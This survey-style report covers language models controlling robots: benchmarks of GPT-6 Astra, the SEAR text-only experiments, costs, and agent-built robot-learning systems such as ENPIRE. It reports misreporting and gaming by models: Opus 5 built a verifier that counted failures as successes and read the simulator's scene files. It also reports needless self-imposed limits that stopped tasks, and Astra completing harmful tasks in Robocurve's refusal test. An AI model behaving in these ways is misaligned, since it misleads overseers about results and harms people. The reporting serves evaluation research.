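Astra arranged number tiles into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no robot policy managed more than 5%. But it built a tower of blocks only 2% of the time, compared with 79% for the best robot policy. In one attempt, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

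Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* argues that Astra's first place depended on the mix of tasks. The figures support this, since DM0.5 would lead Astra by 23.7% to 20.4% without the open-ended category. Astra also received a written description of each task and how it was scored, which the robot policies did not have. GPT-5.5 had the same descriptions and still failed almost completely, so the descriptions cannot explain Astra's improvement over the earlier model.

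Astra was fairly good at using feedback. Zhang and colleagues took eight object-lifting scenes that it had solved and changed the conditions without telling it how. It solved all eight again with the camera images upside down, four with the directions of movement reversed, and three when every movement missed its target, by about 10 cm on average. It was worse at using examples. Its success rate on matched tasks fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when it received one demonstration with images, and to 12.9% when the demonstration was in text. Generalist's robot-trained GEN-1.5, however, could learn short tasks from a single demonstration. Astra may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new scene, but the experiment could not establish the cause.

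Astra had a larger lead on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated object-handling tasks from the chip company NVIDIA. The company's study of the model is *Astranomy*, by Yang, Khetan and Zhang, as cited in *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026). According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8% when it worked in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The best specialised policy on the leaderboard had reached 51.0%, but that result was not part of the same study.

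That lead is too large to be luck, because chance would account for only about 8 percentage points either way even if Astra had attempted each task just once. But the exact score depends on the set-up. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra succeeded 57.1% of the time with a standard budget and 69.2% with ten times that budget.

Specialised policies are improving on RoboLab too. NVIDIA raised the success rate of one of its policies from 28.1% to 36.8% by starting from a model trained on a wider range of action data. RoboLab may also underestimate how well such policies work on real robots, because many of them learned from real camera images and the benchmark uses simulated ones.

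### Real robot arms

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real arms, but stopped because it repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment. They could not complete the official real-world test, so they have no real-world success rate to compare with the simulated one. They judged that Astra understood the tasks better than it carried them out.

Robocurve, a company that builds tests for robots, has collected more real-world results. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) dates Robocurve's first report on Astra to September 4, the day after the model's release. Two weeks later, Robocurve published a test with a pair of arms that cost $2,999 each. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received camera images and set the arms' positions through tool calls. Robocurve included tasks such as putting a power bank in a pot of water and a screwdriver in a toaster to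 see whether the models would refuse.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted (62%), Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80 (43%), and MolmoAct2, a specialised robot model, completed 6 of 71 (8%). Unusual tasks like these favour a model that can work from an instruction alone, because robot-trained models often need some data from a new task before they do it well, as GEN-1 did. But the result shows that Astra outperformed at least one specialised model on physical robots as well as in simulation. About 8% of all the trials failed because an arm overheated.

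In another Robocurve experiment, Astra had to stand three bottles upright. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that with the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then gave it tools, developed with Codex, for adjusting the speed of the arms and sending several commands at once. With these tools, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts and took a median of four minutes. If the tools had made no difference, a gap in success rate this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The model was the same in both cases, so better software around a model can greatly improve how it controls a robot.

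### Humanoids, dishes and laundry

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, previewed AA-Robotics v0.1, in which language models control a physical robot arm in its laboratory. In November it published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which covers nine models controlling a simulated G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. The models write and run code to direct the robot. A separate controller handles balance, which the models failed to do in Anthropic's humanoid tests.

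Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. Scores are out of 100 and include credit for partial progress. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. The original GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months before the test, scored 46.1.

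All nine models walked a robot through a warehouse without disturbing a package on any attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano, got every sum right on an abacus and fitted every part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Most of these tasks need careful positioning but little gripping. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together got five dishes into the rack. None put any laundry into the washing machine.

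Laurente-Ticong reports that the models had persistent trouble with grasping. Whenever a model placed a box on the shelf, it had carried the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. This method works for a box but not for a shirt. In a separate test, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. The test took place in simulation, where cloth and finger contact are difficult to model, so the failures may partly reflect the simulator. But they match the weakness with contact that Zhang and colleagues found in Astra.

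Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark first published on November 28, tests whole jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café. Nine models attempted 16 of these jobs in simulation. The Vietnamese article *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one when the models controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera. No model completed any job when it had to control a complete two-armed robot. The free-floating grippers weren't limited by a robot's joints, so the robot's body accounts for much of the difference.

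Longer jobs are also harder to complete. Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 short tasks (57.5%), each starting from a prepared state. If a job consisted of five such tasks, each with an independent 57.5% chance of success, the model would complete the whole job about 6% of the time. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes could do better, but some early mistakes, such as dropping a cup, may make the rest of the job impossible.

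### Time and cost

Even when a general-purpose model succeeds more often than a specialised policy, it usually takes longer and costs more. The table lists the results for which the evaluators reported time or cost. Costs cover only the use of the AI model.

| System and test | Success rate | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, direct control, RoboLab-120 | 66.3% | About 18.6 seconds per decision | $1.96 per success |
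| GPT-6 Astra in a Codex session, RoboLab-120 | 74.8% | Not reported | $36.40 per success |
| NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, RoboLab-120 | 36.8% | Milliseconds per decision | Not reported |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.5, RoboLab-120 | 28.0% | Milliseconds per decision | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, three real bottles, original controls | 5 of 10 | 16.6 minutes | $164.34 per attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra, three real bottles, improved controls | 10 of 10 | 4 minutes | $12.72 per attempt |

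The Codex session raised Astra's success rate on RoboLab by 8.5 percentage points, but each success cost about 19 times as much. If the cost per success includes failed attempts, 100 attempts would cost about $130 with direct control and $2,720 with the session, or about $305 for each additional success. That might be worth paying for a rare and important task, but not for a routine one such as putting away cups.

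Better controls made a much bigger difference in the bottle test, cutting the cost per success, including failed attempts, from about $329 to $12.72. But $12.72 for four minutes of work is still roughly $190 an hour, excluding the cost of the robot. A fast policy that can do the task is the better choice for repetitive work.

A language model can also leave physical contact with objects to a trained policy. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a system in which Astra corrects the target and moves the gripper into a good starting position before the trained policy, π0.5, takes over. The combined system succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Over 50 attempts each, it used about 12.5 million tokens per attempt, compared with 22.6 million for Astra alone.

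Prices and response times could fall quickly, as both have in other uses of language models. But lower prices wouldn't by themselves remove the need for a network connection. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, which would probably still need a small local model in case the connection failed.

### OpenAI reorganises its robotics team

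In November 2026, OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team. According to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), which summarises a Fortune report, the researchers joined the main research group, while the applied robotics and hardware teams moved to the product organisation. A spokesperson said that at the start of the year OpenAI's researchers had expected robotics to build on video models such as Sora, but changed their minds when general-purpose models, including Astra, proved directly useful for robots.

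OpenAI had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, a year after its robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said at the time that a shortage of data was holding robotics back, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021). The company turned to fields with more data, and in 2026 it concluded that models built largely on data from those fields could run robots.

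Roboticists disagree about what the change means. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University takes it as a sign that OpenAI now sees robotics as one more application of general intelligence, like legal work, rather than as a special problem. Shi still expects robots to need small, specialised models on board, because language models are slow and run on remote servers. Russ Tedrake, a professor at MIT who also runs Walden Robotics, says robotics companies have an advantage over AI laboratories because they already have robots working in places such as factories, and the data from that work help them adapt to each task. Pete Florence, a co-founder of Generalist, thinks it is unclear whether any current model will dominate robotics in the long run.

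Both sides have commercial interests, since Tedrake and Florence have companies to defend and OpenAI sells general-purpose models. OpenAI also had a financial reason to reorganise. Its operating losses reportedly reached $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked staff to drop "side quests". But it doesn't seem to be retreating from robotics, as unwire.hk reports that it is still developing a humanoid, which Altman aims to show publicly in 2027. The reorganisation is good evidence of where OpenAI expects progress to come from, but the benchmark results are better evidence of whether that expectation is right.

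### What "no robot training" means

NVIDIA didn't fine-tune Astra on robot data for the RoboLab tests, and Zhang and colleagues kept its weights fixed for theirs. Neither fact rules out that OpenAI trained it on robot data before release, so the common description of Astra as a model without robot training may be true only of what the evaluators did.

OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's training data, so it is unknown whether the data included robot recordings. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI could have included robot recordings, since it had people collecting them. *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*, Briefly's digest of reporting by Business Insider, describes a laboratory where about 100 data collectors taught a robot arm to do household tasks.

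Even without them, the model's training data would have included a lot about robots, because the web contains robotics textbooks, control software, simulator code and videos of robot arms. Images can help a model locate a cup, and code can teach it to convert between a camera's coordinates and a robot's. OpenAI may also have used simulated robots for reinforcement learning. If so, Astra would still have learned without a physical body, but its success would be weaker evidence that skills from ordinary text and software carry over to robots.

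Astra does well on tasks that require understanding an instruction and poorly on those that require precise contact, as one would expect if most of its skill came from general training. Its successes with reversed directions also suggest that it was using feedback and not just repeating memorised movements. Neither point rules out training on robot data. A modest amount could have taught Astra how to position a gripper without teaching it to handle objects well, which might help explain why it did so much better than GPT-5.5.

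Claude Fable 5.1's results on real robot arms make it less likely that the ability depends on something specific to OpenAI's data, although Anthropic's model also takes in images. A text-only model would be a cleaner test because it can't have learned from a robot's camera recordings, and Wang and colleagues used one in their *SEAR* experiments.

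## Whether a text-only model can control a robot through tools

In *SEAR* (October 2026), Wang and colleagues at the company Luma AI tested seven language models on 330 simulated tasks and five tasks with real robot arms. The text-only model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, can write a program that sends a camera image to other software and uses the numbers that come back. They compared it with multimodal models that had the same tools, but only in simulation.

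### How the SEAR experiment worked

The simulated tasks came in five families. The easiest, robosuite, has seven tasks, such as lifting a cube. LIBERO has 40 household tasks, and LIBERO-PRO has 160 variations on them with different wording, objects, layouts or goals. LIBERO-RIG adds a hidden hardware fault, such as a moved camera, to 18 LIBERO tasks. The hardest family is 105 RoboLab tasks, which have cluttered scenes and run on a different physics engine.

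In the main tests, each model had an hour to practise a task, or two hours on RoboLab. It wrote a control program, ran it in the simulator, looked for the cause of any failure and revised the code. The model's weights never changed. When time ran out, the harness froze the program, and a separate judge ran it from ten starting states the model had never seen. In some runs, the model also started with a library of code and notes from earlier tasks and added to it.

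A rising success rate in such a set-up doesn't prove that the model is learning. If a model has a 20% chance of writing a good program at each attempt, three independent attempts will produce at least one good program 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Wang and colleagues therefore also split the practice time into three fresh attempts and kept the program that did best in checks during practice. They gave other runs the full time but no library, and repeated the main runs three times to see how much luck affected the results.

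On RoboLab, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.1% with three short attempts, 61.9% with one long session, and 68.0% when it also had a library. More attempts alone therefore don't explain its result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, three short attempts worked slightly better than one long session.

The model was not fully separated from its judge. In 1,533 of its 1,743 RoboLab runs, Opus 5 read the simulator's scene files, which contain the objects' exact shapes. Wang and colleagues allowed this, but a real robot has no such files, so some of the simulated scores may overstate how well the model would control one.

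### From a pixel to a grasp

The tools included SAM 3, a neural network that takes an image and a phrase such as "red mug" and marks the pixels that belong to the object. A depth camera supplies the distance at each pixel. Nearly all of DeepSeek's RoboLab programs combined the two to find an object's position, using the standard formula

X = (u − c)Z/f

where u is the pixel's column, c is the column at the centre of the image, Z is the depth in metres and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose c is 320 and f is 600, and the centre of a cup's rim is in column 470 at a depth of 0.80 metres. Then X = (470 − 320) × 0.80/600 = 0.20 metres. The same formula works for rows, so if the rim is in row 300 and the middle row is 240, it is 0.08 metres from the centre in that direction.

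These distances are measured from the camera, but the arm needs them measured from its own base. If the camera points straight down from 90 cm above the table, over a point 40 cm in front of the arm, and the right side of the image is farthest from the arm, then the rim is 60 cm in front of the arm, 8 cm to the right and 10 cm above the table. None of this requires the language model to see anything. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a program in which a model wrote the formula itself.

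The program still has to decide how to pick up the cup. If the rim is 60 pixels across, it is 60 × 0.80/600 = 0.08 metres wide. A gripper that opens to 8.5 cm would have 2.5 mm to spare on each side, but an error of five pixels would shift the target by 6.7 mm and bring a finger down on the rim. Pinching the rim with one finger inside the cup may work better. The program must also choose an angle that avoids the handle, how far to lower the fingers and how hard to close them. Afterwards it needs to check the grip, for example by reading how far the gripper closed. DeepSeek kept such decisions in its notes as plain numbers. For a box 2.8 cm tall, it wrote that the gripper's reference point should be lowered to 1.6 cm below the top.

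In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3.8-27B similar decisions to make on a real robot arm. Written instructions described how to handle one example of each kind of toy, and the model had to measure colours, sizes and contact heights again for new toys. It succeeded in 30 of 45 trials, which included stacking cups and fitting blocks into matching holes. The system had no trained perception network, but the model could view images and choose the pixels itself.

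Some tasks also need a sense of touch, since a plug may look fully inserted when it is jammed. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra force and touch readings as well as images, and it succeeded in 136 of 150 attempts to insert connectors of 15 types. The model took seconds to make each decision, and ordinary control software limited the force in the meantime. Force readings are numbers, so a text-only model could use them too, but Shan and colleagues tested only multimodal models.

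### DeepSeek against Gemini

The closest match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was Google's multimodal Gemini 3.6 Flash. Both score 34 on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability, and both used the same coding tool. The table gives their success rates but omits LIBERO-RIG, because a later DeepSeek model ran those tasks.

| Task family | DeepSeek, no library | Gemini, no library | DeepSeek, with library | Gemini, with library |
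|---|---|---|---|---|
| robosuite | 70.0% | 70.5% | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| LIBERO | 59.3% | 71.4% | 65.9% | 82.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO | 57.5% | 63.5% | 75.5% | 76.2% |
| RoboLab | 23.1% | 18.3% | 30.7% (58 tasks) | 22.6% (same 58 tasks) |

DeepSeek's 4.8-point lead on RoboLab could be luck, because repeated runs of the same model typically differed by 2 to 4 percentage points and each model was run only three times. With three short attempts, Gemini led instead, by 21.1% to 14.8%. Each short attempt lasted only 40 minutes, and DeepSeek typically needed about an hour in the runs where it succeeded. Gemini's lead on LIBERO is larger and more reliable. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek had no fallback when SAM 3 missed an object.

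A bigger problem with the comparison is that Gemini could view images but did so in only 2% of its runs, so in practice both models relied on SAM 3. GPT-5.6 Sol provides better evidence that a model doesn't need to view the scene. It never opened an image, yet it scored 46.9% on RoboLab without a library, twice DeepSeek's score. However, its training included images, which may have helped.

Opus 5, which had the highest score in every family, viewed six or seven images per run, mostly to work out why a program had failed. It edited its code after 38% of these views and after 24% of its other steps. Images may therefore have helped it find mistakes, but its lead could also come from better programming.

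LIBERO is a weak test of vision. *Let It Be Simple*, a 2026 study of robot policies, reports that a trained policy given no images still succeeded in 82% to 96% of attempts on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, partly because the objects stay in much the same places. On the fourth group, which has longer tasks, it succeeded in only 32%. RoboLab, which varies its scenes more, is the better test.

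The failures on RoboLab point to grasping as the main difficulty. Across 21,552 attempts, an object's distance, its rotation and the clutter around it barely predicted success. In attempts where programs recorded the gripper's opening, the gripper had closed on air in 78% of failures and 18% of successes. Wang and colleagues conclude that perception wasn't the bottleneck. But a gripper can also close on air because the program has the object's position slightly wrong, so these figures don't fully separate grasping errors from perception errors.

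### Whether sight has only moved into the tools

The system as a whole still relies heavily on vision, which SAM 3 supplies from outside the language model. In checks during practice, Gemini's programs averaged 39% when they used SAM 3 and 2% when they didn't.

Success also depends on the model using the tools. Every model had the same tools, yet success on RoboLab without a library ranged from 18.3% to 61.9%. Wang and colleagues withdrew another model, Inkling-small, because it produced so few working programs. Much of the difference must therefore come from how well a model reasons and writes code.

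Fu and colleagues varied the tools instead, and their 12 models did worse without ready-made functions for jobs such as choosing a grasp. With only simpler functions, no model's first program was as reliable as those of experienced roboticists, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. The models succeeded less often when they were given camera images after each attempt than when they were given only the program's text output. They did best when a separate vision model described the scene in words. These models were from 2025 or earlier. In Anthropic's later test, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly better with images than with text, which suggests that newer models use images better.

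Fu and colleagues also trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by reinforcement learning in simulation. When asked to put a red cube on a green one, the untrained model wrote a program that moved the gripper over the green cube and opened it without picking up the red one. After training, the model wrote a program that grasped the red cube first and calculated the right height from the sizes of both cubes. The researchers then ran the model's programs on a real arm, with 25 trials per task.

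| Program written by | Lifting a cube | Stacking two cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 24% | 12% |
| Qwen after training | 84% | 76% |
| Human experts | 92% | 84% |

This is the clearest case of a text-only model controlling a real robot. The whole system could stack cubes on a table. Qwen learned the order of the steps and some geometry without a robot, but it did not learn to recognise a cube or choose a grasp, because other software supplied the cubes' positions and the grasps.

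It is less certain how much vision a language model can replace with code. In *OpenRUA* (2026), an agent running Opus 5 wrote code to separate objects by their height in the depth data and to reconstruct the scene. A depth image is a grid of numbers, so a text-only model could write similar code. But Opus also viewed the pictures its code produced, and a mug and a small bowl can't be distinguished by height alone. To tell them apart, a text-only model needs a tool trained on images or a person who describes the scene.

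### Transfer of saved code

If a model contributes code, that code should be reusable elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, reuse worked for general routines but much less well for solutions to particular tasks. Opus 5 wrote a routine for pinching a rim because one bowl in LIBERO was wider than the gripper, and 66 of its later programs used that routine. Kimi K3, a multimodal Chinese model, failed all ten trials of putting a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl because the gripper's fingers landed on top of the banana. All ten trials succeeded when it was given a routine from an earlier banana task that found the fruit's long axis and gripped across it.

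Some models also reused code across simulators. In the first half of RoboLab, about half of Opus's programs and two-fifths of Kimi's imported routines that the models had written for the other physics engine, mostly for controlling the arm and gripping objects. DeepSeek, the text-only model, imported none and rarely reused its own code on RoboLab. But its library raised its success rate on LIBERO-PRO by 18 percentage points, the largest gain any model made there, so it could benefit from experience even though it didn't carry routines to a new simulator.

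A model can also benefit from code and notes saved by another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% on RoboLab without a library and 42.4% with its own, which held many settings that suited only the original task. It scored 55.7% with Kimi's library and 60.6% with Opus's. Its weights were the same each time, so the improvement came from the saved code and notes.

On average, libraries added 12 points where a model already succeeded 30% to 80% of the time, and less than 1 point where it succeeded more often. They added 3 points where it succeeded less often, since a model that rarely succeeds has little worth saving to a library.

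### Distance from practice

Models succeeded less often as tasks became less like the ones they had practised. The next table gives results for Opus 5's programs and for a VLA that Opus 5 trained on successful runs of those programs.

| Test | Code | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| New starting states of practised tasks | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Same tasks, with changed scenes or hardware faults | 59.7% | 55.3% |
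| New tasks in the same simulator | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| New tasks in a new simulator | 28.7% | 10.2% |

The last two rows reflect more than distance. In those tests, Opus had to practise without knowing the tasks and without a judge to check its work, which makes practice harder even in a familiar simulator. Opus 5 is also multimodal, so the exact figures might differ for a text-only model.

Opus's programs kept a success rate of 90% under hardware faults that left the main camera in place, such as worn gripper pads, because they located the object again before each movement. When that camera moved, their success rate fell to 9%, while the VLA's was 69%.

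The earlier cup example shows why. The program uses an assumed camera position and angle to convert distances from the camera into positions for the arm. If the camera tilts by 5 degrees, a point 0.80 metres away appears to shift by about 7 cm (0.80 × tan 5°), nearly the width of the cup. SAM 3 can still find the cup in the image, but the arm goes to the wrong place. As *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) explains, a program that runs without the model can handle only the cases it checks for, and these programs never checked the camera's position or angle.

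An engineer could fix this by having the program look for a marker at a known position and recalculate the camera's angle. The failure therefore has more to do with the program being frozen than with the model being text-only. VLAs are also vulnerable to camera movement. Wang and colleagues cite a separate test in which it reduced the success rate of eight VLAs from 93% to 45%.

### The false verifier

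Libraries can preserve mistakes too. When Opus 5 practised without a judge, it had to write its own verifier. In one run, it tuned the verifier on 16 attempts, three of which had failed. The object hadn't moved in any of the three failures, so they were poor examples of what a failure can look like. The verifier later counted 699 attempts as successes, but 91% of them were failures.

The program stopped whenever the verifier reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another try at the grasp. Opus recorded the verifier's conclusion as a fact in its notes, which carried over to every later session. That run finished with a success rate of 4.6%. Two runs with the same set-up but without the faulty verifier reached 15.5% and 23.6%. A model with better vision might have caught the mistake, but an independent check of a few supposed successes would also have caught it.

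### Results on real arms

Wang and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms. None of these models is text-only. They also began with empty libraries, so the results don't measure transfer from simulation.

The five tasks were putting a banana in a bowl, pushing a T-shaped block onto its outline, standing a cup upright, stacking blocks and spelling "SEAR" with letter blocks. Each model practised each task for up to 12 hours and also had to learn to reset it. A person then set up new scenes, ten per task for the frozen programs and five per task for live control. The scores include partial credit.

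| Model | Frozen program | Live control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.6% | Not tested |

Astra's result is the strongest evidence in the study for letting the model view the scene. In live control it requested about one image per arm movement, and in at least 9 of its 25 trials it used a new image to notice and correct a mistake. A text-only model could use SAM 3 to get the object's position before each movement, but nobody in this study tried that on a real arm. Fable, by contrast, wrote scripts that issued 99% of its commands even in live control, which may be why its two scores are so close. A typical trial took 12.8 minutes in live control and 3.8 minutes with a frozen program. Each model had only one practice run, so the ranking could easily change.

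Success in practice did not reliably predict these scores. Six practice runs ended early because the model had succeeded ten times in a row, but only one of the resulting frozen programs succeeded in all ten new scenes, and two succeeded in just four. The models reset the practice scenes themselves and rarely created difficult ones. In Opus's practice with the T-shaped block, 10 of 64 starts required turning it by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

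Wang and colleagues examined 116 failures and partial failures and found that none of the scenes was physically impossible. In 87 cases, the program stopped because of a limit or rule that the model had written, often after a single mishap. Fable, for instance, limited the arm's reach to 49 cm with the gripper pointing straight down, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended the reach to 56 cm. Opus had a simpler problem in the spelling task, where it knocked the letter S off the table in the fourth hour and recorded that the word could no longer be completed. It then made another 62 attempts, although revising its code could not return the letter to the table.

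## Whether AI agents can build their own robot-learning systems

In the SEAR trials, people supplied the arms, cameras, vision tools and final tests, and the models wrote the programs. A more ambitious claim is that a model trained mainly on digital work could, under human direction, build the systems that it or a successor would use to learn from the physical world. If so, the model's own lack of physical skill would matter less, because even if it couldn't grip a wet cup, it could still set up the training that teaches a robot to do so.

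The claim that AI agents can build their own robot-learning systems can be read in a modest or a strong sense. In the modest sense, people choose the task and buy the robot, the model writes the software, and the result is a better robot program or a better separate policy. In the strong sense, the model also obtains or designs the machines, decides what to practise and uses the results in its own training. Experiments so far have tested the modest sense, since people chose the tasks and the language models' weights never changed.

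### What a physical learning system needs

To practise putting a cup on a shelf overnight with nobody in the room, a robot needs a working arm and sensors, safety limits that keep it from damaging the camera, and a reset that returns the cup to the table. It also needs a verifier to check whether the cup is standing on the shelf, and software to record each attempt and use the records to improve the policy. Finally, it needs an evaluation on new arrangements to show whether the policy has improved.

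In three projects from 2026, agents supplied some of these parts. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents improved policies through practice on real robot arms. In *GaP*, short for Graph-as-Policy (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents assembled robot programs from ready-made skills and rehearsed them in simulation. In *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents turned a single demonstration into a simulated world for practice. The table lists who or what supplied each part.

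| Part | ENPIRE | GaP | RESET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and sensors | People | People | People |
| Safety limits in practice | People and agents | Practice was in simulation | Practice was in simulation |
| Resets | Agents, with human feedback | Simulator | Simulator |
| Verifier | Agents, from examples that people recorded | People defined success, and the simulator checked it | Software, from the demonstration; a person confirmed it |
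| Data handling | Software written by people | Software written by people | Software written by people |
| Improving the policy or program | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Evaluation on real robots | The agents' verifier | Trials that people set up | Trials that people set up |

### Project Fetch

Someone has to connect to a robot before it can practise anything. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

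Claude helped most with connecting to the robot dog and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some incorrect online advice, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. But once it had connected, that team wrote its control program faster. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball on its own. There was only one team with Claude and one without, so some of the difference could be due to the people or to luck.

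In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks without the teams. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first prompt, approved commands and told Claude Opus 4.7 when to go on to the next task. The model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds, averaged over three trials, to complete all four tasks that both teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Opus 4.1, the model from the first experiment, had failed to connect to the robot without help.

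Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It steered the dog behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. People using the handheld controller managed this with practice, by watching where the ball went after each nudge and adjusting the next one. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the hardware was capable of the task.

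Opus saved time almost entirely on digital work, such as choosing how to connect to the robot and writing code to read its sensors. Ilie and colleagues note that none of the tasks required a new policy for controlling the dog's motors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose model can get an unfamiliar robot running, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model can then teach that robot a skill.

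### ENPIRE: practice on real arms

ENPIRE, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, has AI agents teach robots. In the first stage, the agents build everything needed for practice, with guidance from people. In the second, they improve the robot's policy unattended. One of the tasks was to insert pins into holes 4 mm wide.

The first stage starts with limits on where the arms can move. If an arm leaves the safe region, the attempt ends and counts as a failure. The grippers also close with limited force, so a misaligned pin makes the arm stall instead of breaking something.

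The agent next writes the verifier, a program that outputs 1 for success and 0 for failure. People first record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specify how accurate and how fast the verifier must be. The agent then writes the program, tests it on the labelled recordings and revises it. For the pins, the verifier combined the pin's alignment in the camera image, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force. To tell whether a zip tie was fastened, the verifier used two cameras, because a single view could be misleading, and returned a result in under 150 milliseconds.

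The agent then writes the reset by combining existing tools for finding objects, tracking them and planning movements. In the task of seating a graphics card in a motherboard, the reset finds the card, pulls it out and carries it back, while readings from the gripper's motor show whether the card is slipping. For difficult tasks, the reset returns the robot to the point just before the hard part, for example with the pin already above the hole, so the robot doesn't waste time practising what it can already do.

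After people have assessed these programs, the harness fixes them in place. An agent can't raise its score later by rewriting the test.

In the second stage, each agent has to reach 100% success over 50 consecutive attempts. It reads research papers, forms a hypothesis, edits the training code, runs the new policy on the robot and studies the recordings. The agents tried imitation, several forms of reinforcement learning and mixtures of the two. In one run on the pin task, a change that kept a reinforcement-learning policy close to the behaviour in its example data produced the largest gain, 10.8 percentage points. Later adjustments to the training settings and the controller added about one point each.

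Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on pushing a T-shaped block onto its outline, organising pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. However, an attempt counted as a success if the robot completed the task within eight retries. If every try were independent, a policy that succeeded only 40% of the time would reach the same score:

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁹ ≈ 0.99

The real tries were not independent, since the robot could react to what had just gone wrong, and Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that recovery matters in practice. A retry takes only a few seconds when the robot is handling a block on a table, but with a cup that breaks when it falls, only the first try's success rate matters, and it could be far below 99%.

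Tests on real robots also revealed a weakness that had not appeared in simulation. On a simulated version of the T-block task, all three agents succeeded by writing and revising control programs. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6 took twice as long. On the real task, two of the three failed. Friction, the arms and the movement of the block all varied from trial to trial, so it was harder for an agent to tell whether a change to the program had helped. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*, Codex did best in most of the comparisons. These models date from the first half of 2026, and their successors are much better at controlling robots.

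In a simplified version of the task, Xiao and colleagues also took away Codex's ability to view images but let it write code to extract information from them. Codex still solved the task, later than when it could view images but faster than a version that had to get descriptions from a separate vision model. This fits the evidence from SEAR that code can replace some of what a model would otherwise have to view. It doesn't test a text-only model, though, because GPT-5.5 had learned from images in training.

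Each of ENPIRE's eight stations had two arms, cameras, a computer and its own agent. The agents worked on different ideas at the same time and copied successful code from one another. The table compares one station with eight. Robot-hours are the number of stations multiplied by the time.

| Task | One station | Eight stations | Robot-hours, one station | Robot-hours, eight stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
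| T-shaped block | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 | 16 |
| Pins | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | More than 1.5 | 5.3 |

Using eight times as many robots made learning a little more than twice as fast. Each robot was idle for more of the time because its agent had to read more of the other agents' work, and the number of tokens needed for a successful policy rose by a much larger factor than the time fell. Adding robots is therefore useful when speed matters, but this way of organising them leaves a large share of their capacity unused.

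"Unattended" describes the research loop and not necessarily the upkeep of the machines. Xiao and colleagues thank five people for operating the fleet.

### Simulators and robot programs written by agents

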